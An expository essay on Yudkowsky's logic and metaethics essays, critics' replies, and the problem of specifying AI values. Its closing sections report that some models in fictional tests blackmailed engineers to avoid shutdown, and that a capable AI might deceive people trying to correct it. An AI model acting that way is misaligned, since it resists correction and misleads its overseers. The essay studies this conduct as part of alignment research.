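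Logicians call such objects nonstandard numbers, and a structure that has one has infinitely many. If c is nonstandard, c + c is larger than c plus any ordinary number, so it lies on a later chain. Half of c, rounded down if necessary, lies on an earlier nonstandard chain. The nonstandard chains have no first or last, and between any two there is another. The second-order axioms exclude nonstandard numbers because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the compactness theorem does not hold for second-order logic.

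Nonstandard numbers also explain how two theorems by Kurt Gödel can both be correct. His completeness theorem shows that first-order logic can derive from a set of axioms every sentence that holds in all models of those axioms. His incompleteness theorem depends on encoding sentences and proofs as numbers. For example, one can encode the list 3, 7, 1, 4 as 2³ × 3⁷ × 5¹ × 7⁴, or 210,039,480, and recover the list by factorising. Gödel used such a code to write a sentence about numbers that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of this sentence from the first-order axioms". If the axioms are consistent, they don't prove the sentence, so it is true.

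The Gödel sentence is true of the ordinary numbers but has no proof, so by the completeness theorem it is false in some model of the axioms. That model contains a nonstandard number that fits the arithmetical description of a proof of the sentence, though the supposed proof has infinitely many steps.

Yudkowsky uses this against people who think Gödel showed that humans are superior to machines. They argue that humans can see that the Gödel sentence is true, while a formal system can't prove it. But the sentence doesn't follow from the first-order axioms, so a system can derive all their consequences without deriving it. A person who sees that it is true is thinking only of the ordinary numbers and trusting that the axioms are consistent.

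The choice between first-order and second-order axioms can affect predictions. Imagine a computer that searches for a contradiction in first-order arithmetic and stops if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the computer never stops. The first-order axioms don't imply that it never stops, because in some of their models it stops after a nonstandard number of steps, but the second-order axioms do. However, second-order logic has no complete proof procedure. If a computer could derive all the consequences of the second-order axioms, it could list every truth about numbers, which Gödel's work rules out.

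### Landsburg's objection

Twelve days after *Logical Pinpointing* appeared, the economist Steven Landsburg replied on his blog with *Accounting for Numbers* (Landsburg, 2012). He accepts that the second-order axioms single out the numbers, but calls Yudkowsky's conclusion "disastrously wrong". He argues that logic works mechanically on the form of sentences. From "all bachelors are unmarried" and "Walter is a bachelor", anyone can infer that Walter is unmarried without knowing what a bachelor is. No mechanical procedure yields all second-order consequences, so people have to understand the sentences before they can work out what follows. Yudkowsky wanted to derive the meaning of "number" from inference, but second-order inference already depends on meaning.

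Landsburg adds that the proof of uniqueness relies on set theory, the theory of collections. Yudkowsky has therefore explained numbers using sets, which mathematicians began to study formally only thousands of years after numbers.

He overstated one point at first, writing that no computer can check second-order proofs. When readers questioned this, he explained that a computer can check a proof that uses a specified list of rules, but that no such list covers every consequence. He also told Yudkowsky that he hadn't read the essay on kittens, where "follows" means "holds in every model" rather than "can be derived by rules". Under that definition, the study of numbers is the study of what follows from the axioms. But the definition refers to all models, and in second-order logic to all properties of the objects in them, which makes the complaint about sets harder to answer.

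Landsburg thinks that numbers exist independently of people and that we perceive them directly by intuition. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether he believed that humans are uncomputable, and Landsburg said no. The question matters because a mind that works like a computer can't produce every truth about numbers either. Landsburg could reply that perceiving the numbers doesn't require knowing everything about them, but then Yudkowsky could say the same about understanding "all properties".

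Landsburg also doubts that the imaginary logician is possible. He argues that anyone who understands logic understands proofs, which are sequences of steps, and that anyone who understands sequences already knows a lot about numbers. His readers answered that a person can think in sequence without having the idea of a sequence. A comment under the LessWrong post *Gap in understanding of Logical Pinpointing* raises a circularity that is harder to avoid. The proof that the second-order axioms have only one model uses the ordinary numbers and induction on them.

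### Replies and what survives

The best defence of Yudkowsky came from a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Steven Landsburg "Accounting for Numbers"*. Suppose two people claim to perceive the numbers. One argues that 0 is turquoise, and that the successor of every turquoise number is turquoise, so all numbers are turquoise. The other replies that this covers only the "small" numbers. To show that the second person is misusing the word "number", the first has to state the induction axiom. So even someone who shares Landsburg's view needs the axiom to say which objects he perceives.

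A critic in the thread answered that the axiom is only as definite as the phrase "all properties". Different models of set theory contain different collections of numbers, the critic argued, and second-order logic sweeps the problem "under the carpet". A sentence of arithmetic that expresses the consistency of set theory can be true in one model and false in another. The defender replied that the numbers then differ between the models, and that nothing resolves the ambiguity. He claimed only that induction identifies the right objects within whatever set theory one starts from, which is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

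The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this dependence. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Yet there is a second-order sentence, using only logical vocabulary, that has a model if and only if the hypothesis is true.

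Yudkowsky took up the dispute in a later dialogue, which gives the sceptic strong arguments. Second-order proofs look just like first-order proofs about two sorts of object, numbers and collections of numbers. The extra power comes only from taking "all collections" to mean every possible collection. Suppose a species lacked this idea but insisted that one model of arithmetic was "fleemer" than the others. If they couldn't connect the word to anything else, it would be as empty as "post-utopian". The sceptic suspects that the word "standard" is just as empty when applied to numbers.

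Yudkowsky answers with a prediction about the physical world. He expects a computer searching for a contradiction in arithmetic to run forever. The sceptic replies that first-order set theory supports the same prediction, since it proves arithmetic consistent. But Yudkowsky would also expect a computer searching for a contradiction in set theory to run forever, and set theory can't prove that unless it is inconsistent. He argues that someone who adopts a stronger theory to justify each new prediction has been assuming all along that only ordinary numbers of steps will ever occur. It would also be odd if every axiom on the infinite first-order list were true of time for no common reason, and the single second-order axiom supplies one.

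This is good evidence that people reason as if there were one true set of numbers, but it doesn't show that their words single it out. Yudkowsky says he is still working out how to make an AI reason this way, and he lets the sceptic suggest that belief in second-order logic is only what thinking in first-order set theory feels like.

In *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* (2012), the logician Jouko Väänänen also concludes that it is very difficult to see any real difference between the two positions. In *Second order logic and set theory*, he recommends thinking of first-order set theory as a very high-order logic.

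His work on what he calls internal categoricity suggests how much of Yudkowsky's claim can be saved. The proof that any two number structures have the same form uses only the standard rules of second-order logic, so a computer can check it. Two people can therefore prove that their numbers match without first settling what "all properties" covers, provided that each allows the other's terms in the induction axiom. The person who accepts only "small" numbers as turquoise refuses to allow them. An outsider could still interpret everything both people say in a nonstandard way, so the proof shows that they agree with each other but not that they are talking about one particular structure.

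Landsburg is therefore right that the axioms can't give the idea of number to someone who has nothing like it, but they can separate the numbers from loops and stray chains for someone who already understands what an arbitrary collection is. The sentence 2 + 2 = 4, which started the discussion, doesn't require that understanding. The calculation above uses only first-order rules, so its result holds in every model of arithmetic, including nonstandard ones. The dispute concerns sentences such as "this computer will never stop", whose truth can depend on which numbers there are.

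## Moral statements and the specification of AI values

The series has now described two ways of talking about things, by tracing causes to something in the world and by stating axioms that single out a structure. Many ordinary sentences need both. In *Mixed Reference* (2012), Yudkowsky imagines a pile of two apples and a pile of three on a table, and says that multiplying the two numbers gives six. There are only five apples, so the six can't be found on the table. But the sentence isn't pure mathematics either, because taking an apple away would make it false.

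To work out what makes the sentence true, Yudkowsky first traces what the speaker sees back through its causes to the table. The speaker then groups the particles there into apples. Apples don't appear in the laws of physics, but statements about them can still be true. Similarly, an engineer's computer model of a Boeing 747 may contain nothing that represents a quark, and it is still true that the plane has wings. The speaker then counts each pile and multiplies, operations defined by the axioms of arithmetic. The sentence describes the world because only some tables give the answer six. Piles of one and six apples would also give six, but two piles of two would give four.

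Yudkowsky calls this mixed reference. He reads "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" the same way, as a rule for altering causal models applied to a model of what actually happened. His "Great Reductionist Thesis" is that everything meaningful can eventually be put in causal terms, logical terms or a mixture of the two. He admits that much of this work remains to be done, including for conscious experience and for the probabilities in quantum mechanics, which seem to measure how real each outcome is. In a comment, he gave the project about a 50% chance of success.

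Several readers asked why there should be exactly two ingredients. One remarked that the essay could just as well have introduced experiences as a third. Yudkowsky answered that his two are "crisp" and that none of the proposed additions is. That is a reason to keep trying to do without the additions, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

Another reader asked whether the thesis passes its own test. Yudkowsky replied that a finished version would describe a class of possible universes mathematically, then claim as an ordinary matter of fact that ours is one of them. Very little would refute it. Even a world with Time-Turners would fit, since it has an exact logical description. The thesis would fail if, for instance, people had a sense that showed them God directly and that no formal description could capture.

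### Dividing a pie

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky has to explain moral statements without adding morality as a third ingredient. In his example, three people come across an unclaimed pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks a fair division gives equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. None of them baked the pie or worked harder to find it, so "fair" reduces to the procedure of dividing into equal parts, and applying that procedure to one pie and three people gives a third each.

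Xannon's rule sounds more democratic, but a short calculation shows the trouble with it. Suppose Zaire insists that taking everything is fair, and let z be the share that Xannon's rule gives him. Zaire proposes 1, Yancy proposes 1/3, and Xannon proposes whatever the average turns out to be, which is z. So

z = (1 + 1/3 + z) / 3, which gives z = 2/3.

Zaire gets a larger share by asking for too much. If all three people agreed with Xannon's averaging rule, the equation would be z = (z + z + z) / 3, which is true for any share z. The rule gives an answer only when somebody already means something else by "fair". Yudkowsky compares the rule to defining the nonsense word "fzeem" as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem.

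Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky is imposing his own definition. Yudkowsky replies that he is no more doing that than a mathematician who says that two numbers can't have the same successor. The axiom identifies the subject under discussion, and the idea of equal division does the same for fairness.

He had first used the dispute four years earlier, in the dialogue *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Readers then came up with harder cases. One pointed out that nobody would call it fair to give every person on Earth the same amount of insulin. Another asked why Zaire shouldn't divide himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and then merge again.

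Yudkowsky accepts that fairness gets more complicated when people's circumstances differ, and he distinguishes three reasons why they might then disagree. First, they may misapply a standard they share. If there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive, someone might conclude that they should still divide it equally, even though his own idea of fairness implies drawing lots. Second, they may have the facts wrong, such as believing that there are two pies or that Zaire has no feelings. Third, they may be using the word "fair" for different standards, in which case they want different things but don't disagree about fairness.

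### One atom of justice

In Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, Death says that justice and mercy are lies that people need to believe. He challenges his granddaughter Susan to grind the universe to powder, sieve it and show him "one atom of justice". Yudkowsky thinks she should have answered that the sieve would not catch the number six either. Someone who calls the world unjust is comparing it with a standard that is not itself a thing in the world.

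Yudkowsky also argues that morality could not be a physical fact. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the question of whether the gods love what is good because it is good, or whether it is good because they love it. Few people would agree that killing babies would become good if God ordered it. Yudkowsky extends this argument to everything physical. If the rules of morality were carved on a stone tablet, carving different rules would not make killing babies right. He concludes that morality must be a matter of logic, because no change to the world could alter what is right.

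The argument proves less than Yudkowsky suggests, because it works equally well for any fixed standard. No new carving could make three paperclips more than four, either. The argument shows that people use "right" for something that stays the same while the world changes, but not which standard that is.

Yudkowsky illustrates a rival standard with Clippy, an imaginary AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. The comparison helps to separate three questions that are easy to confuse.

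To show what the moral standard contains, Yudkowsky quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and the just distribution of goods. He believes such lists reflect a definite ranking of actions and outcomes, although nobody can write it down. Even if somebody did, readers could still ask whether the things it ranked highly were really right. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this point about every proposed definition of "good". Yudkowsky thinks the question would remain open because people can't inspect how their own brains work, so they wouldn't recognise an exact description of their own standard.

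Humans care about that standard because of how their brains evolved. A different history could have produced creatures that cared about something else, but on Yudkowsky's view it would not have changed what is right. His example is the pleasure he takes in elegant proofs, which are unexpectedly short or general. If someone rewired his brain to feel the same pleasure at proofs containing many vowels, those proofs would not become elegant.

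Yudkowsky says that not every possible mind must care about morality. Clippy's choices are arbitrary and unjustified by the standards people use when they say "arbitrary" and "justified", but Clippy doesn't choose by those standards. A logical fact can affect the world only if something in the world computes it, and Clippy computes only what leads to more paperclips.

Yudkowsky defines every word of praise by the human standard and then finds that humans rank higher, which can look rigged. He accepts that there is no neutral standpoint to judge from. Anyone who asks whether life is really better than paperclips must mean something by "really better", and spelling that out produces another ranking. He insists that this does not deny moral truth. However, many believers in moral truth want a reason that Clippy would have to accept, and his view does not provide one.

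### Is there a single standard?

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied the same month in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012). Dai argued that once mathematicians have checked a proof, they needn't worry that another proof will show the opposite, as long as their system is consistent. But people regularly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. Someone who heard the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, might reach quite different conclusions, and no one can rule out that a person thinking about fairness is moving at random from one view to the next.

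Yudkowsky answered in the comments that by "logical" he meant only that moral talk refers to something abstract, not part of the physical universe. He admitted that he had not given a precise description of morality, and that his own moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes others share. He claimed only that those reasons have a precise description. Dai thought this claim was too weak if it meant that moral thinking follows some algorithm, because thinking about literature does too. He thought it was too strong if it meant that people's reasons form a consistent set of axioms, which nobody has shown.

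A commenter compared today's moralists to the Pythagoreans, who quarrelled over whether irrational numbers exist. Their confusion didn't prevent later mathematicians from reasoning carefully about numbers. Dai replied that he meant only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, not that it is impossible. He added that people looking for the correct decision theory can at least expect it to be simple, whereas human values are probably complicated.

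Dai's point about order seems to me the most serious objection to Yudkowsky's account.

Yudkowsky has not shown that a person's answers to questions about fairness would settle on a single standard. Questioning someone who has only a rough idea of numbers can reveal the axioms of arithmetic, because the answers are consistent however the questions are asked. If a person's answers about fairness depend on the order of the questions, they do not single out one standard, and there may be no standard to find.

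In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie and called moral reasoning a form of applied logic. He thought that Dai's idea of logic was too narrow because it left out inductive and probabilistic reasoning, and that disagreement proves little, since people also deny that vaccines are safe. But he rejected Yudkowsky's statement that morality is logic "all the way down". He argued that logic needs a starting point, and that the assumption that life is better than paperclips comes from the biology of social animals like us, not from logic or physics.

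Some of Pigliucci's readers doubted that the two men disagreed, because Yudkowsky can say that biology explains why humans care about this standard and not about paperclips. Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky couldn't say this without contradicting himself. Yudkowsky can, as long as he separates why humans care about the standard from what the standard is. But the two still disagree about whether beings with another nature could have another morality. Pigliucci thinks they could, because morality depends on the nature of the beings who practise it. Yudkowsky would say that such beings had something other than morality.

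A LessWrong commenter noted that Yancy divides windfalls equally, Zaire might divide them according to desire, and both rules are precise. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had given Zaire no more reason to switch rules than to change his favourite colour. Another commenter replied that disagreement alone doesn't make a standard subjective, since people also disagree about the age of the Earth. The second commenter added that mathematicians who disagree over a definition can each state their own and then reason objectively about what follows.

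That answer is right, but the critic also had a point about choosing between standards. Mathematicians can study any geometry, and physicists can check which one fits the world, but people have no similar way to check which standard of fairness to act on. Even if each person has a definite standard, those standards may differ, and one reader worried that human intuitions are too far apart to be combined into anything coherent.

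### A mind that understands but doesn't care

If "good" names one standard among many, an AI that pursues a different standard need not be making a factual mistake. It could know everything about human morality and predict human moral judgments perfectly, yet continue to make paperclips. More intelligence would not change its goal, because the goal does not depend on a false belief.

People who think that value is built into experience reject this conclusion. Yudkowsky quotes a transhumanist who told him that badness is part of what agony is, so only a being without experiences could fail to prefer heaven to hell. Others argue that an AI able to reason about everything else would also reason its way to moral truths and follow them. Yudkowsky can grant that it would find these truths, but he denies that finding them must change its goals, just as someone can work out which chess move would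 please an opponent without wanting to play it.

The makers of an AI therefore have to convey to it a standard that they follow but cannot state. Yudkowsky had this problem in mind when he wrote about the pie in 2008. He told a commenter who knew political philosophy that he was addressing people who ask "Friendly to who?" The commenter suggested assuming that moral questions have answers that a superintelligence could find. Yudkowsky refused, because it can compute answers only after someone has specified what to compute.

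Rob Bensinger developed the argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), a reply to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. Loosemore held that a machine too confused to understand "maximize human pleasure" would also be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand the instruction, but argued that its programmers have to give it goals earlier, while it is still a simpler program. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the code it grows from. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the later machine will see the error but have no reason to fix it.

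Critics have since objected that Bensinger assumes programmers will write an AI's goals by hand. Developers of large language models train them on vast amounts of text, from which the models learn a great deal about human values, and then shape their behaviour. This removes much of the difficulty about timing, but leaves open whether a model that can explain a value will also act on it.

### Open Problems in Friendly AI

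"Open Problems in Friendly AI", the series for which Yudkowsky wrote these essays as groundwork, dealt with a different part of the task.

In the second publication in that series, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff study how an AI that rewrites itself could keep its goals. They call such an agent "tiling" because each version approves a similar successor, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

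They wanted the AI to use something like mathematical proof because small risks add up. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of corruption within a hundred rewrites would be about 63%. A proof that the goals survive doesn't carry a separate risk at each step if its axioms are true.

But Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, implies that a consistent system of axioms can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs therefore can't give general approval to a successor that relies on the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this, but not for an AI that reasons with probabilities, as any realistic AI would.

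One critic thought there were so many possible AI designs that work on this one would probably never matter. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere. He compared the problem to chess, where someone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power has no hope of building a program that plays well with limited power. The work concerns how to preserve goals, not which goals to preserve, so a successful method would work equally well for Clippy.

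Yudkowsky was still planning to write up more of the problems that autumn. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he needed to describe them as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. The later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* took up similar questions, including how to design agents that behave as intended in situations their programmers never imagined, and agents that tolerate their programmers' errors. Without that tolerance, a very capable AI might have an incentive to deceive the people trying to correct it.

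### Teaching values with written principles

AI companies now try to convey values by training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document in ordinary English, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and says that it plays a crucial role in their training. Anthropic doesn't need a complete formula for goodness, because it can rely on the model's existing understanding of words such as "honest". But the training must make the model act on that understanding, including in situations unlike those it was trained on.

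Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier tests had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on similar cases improved their scores on those tests but not on separate audits. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* pointed out that such training also makes the tests less useful as warning signs.

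Less direct training worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Before a model's final training in reasoning, one version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved AIs. The two versions scored about the same on realistic tests of conversation and agentic work. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the training in reasoning.

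Yudkowsky's account offers a simple explanation for such failures. Many standards agree on any finite set of examples but differ elsewhere, so a model can match its trainers on every case they thought of and still have learned a different standard. But someone who rejects his moral theory can accept this explanation too. The experiments test whether training has conveyed a standard, and their results would be the same whether that standard was a fixed logical object, as Yudkowsky thinks, or depended on human nature, as Pigliucci thinks.
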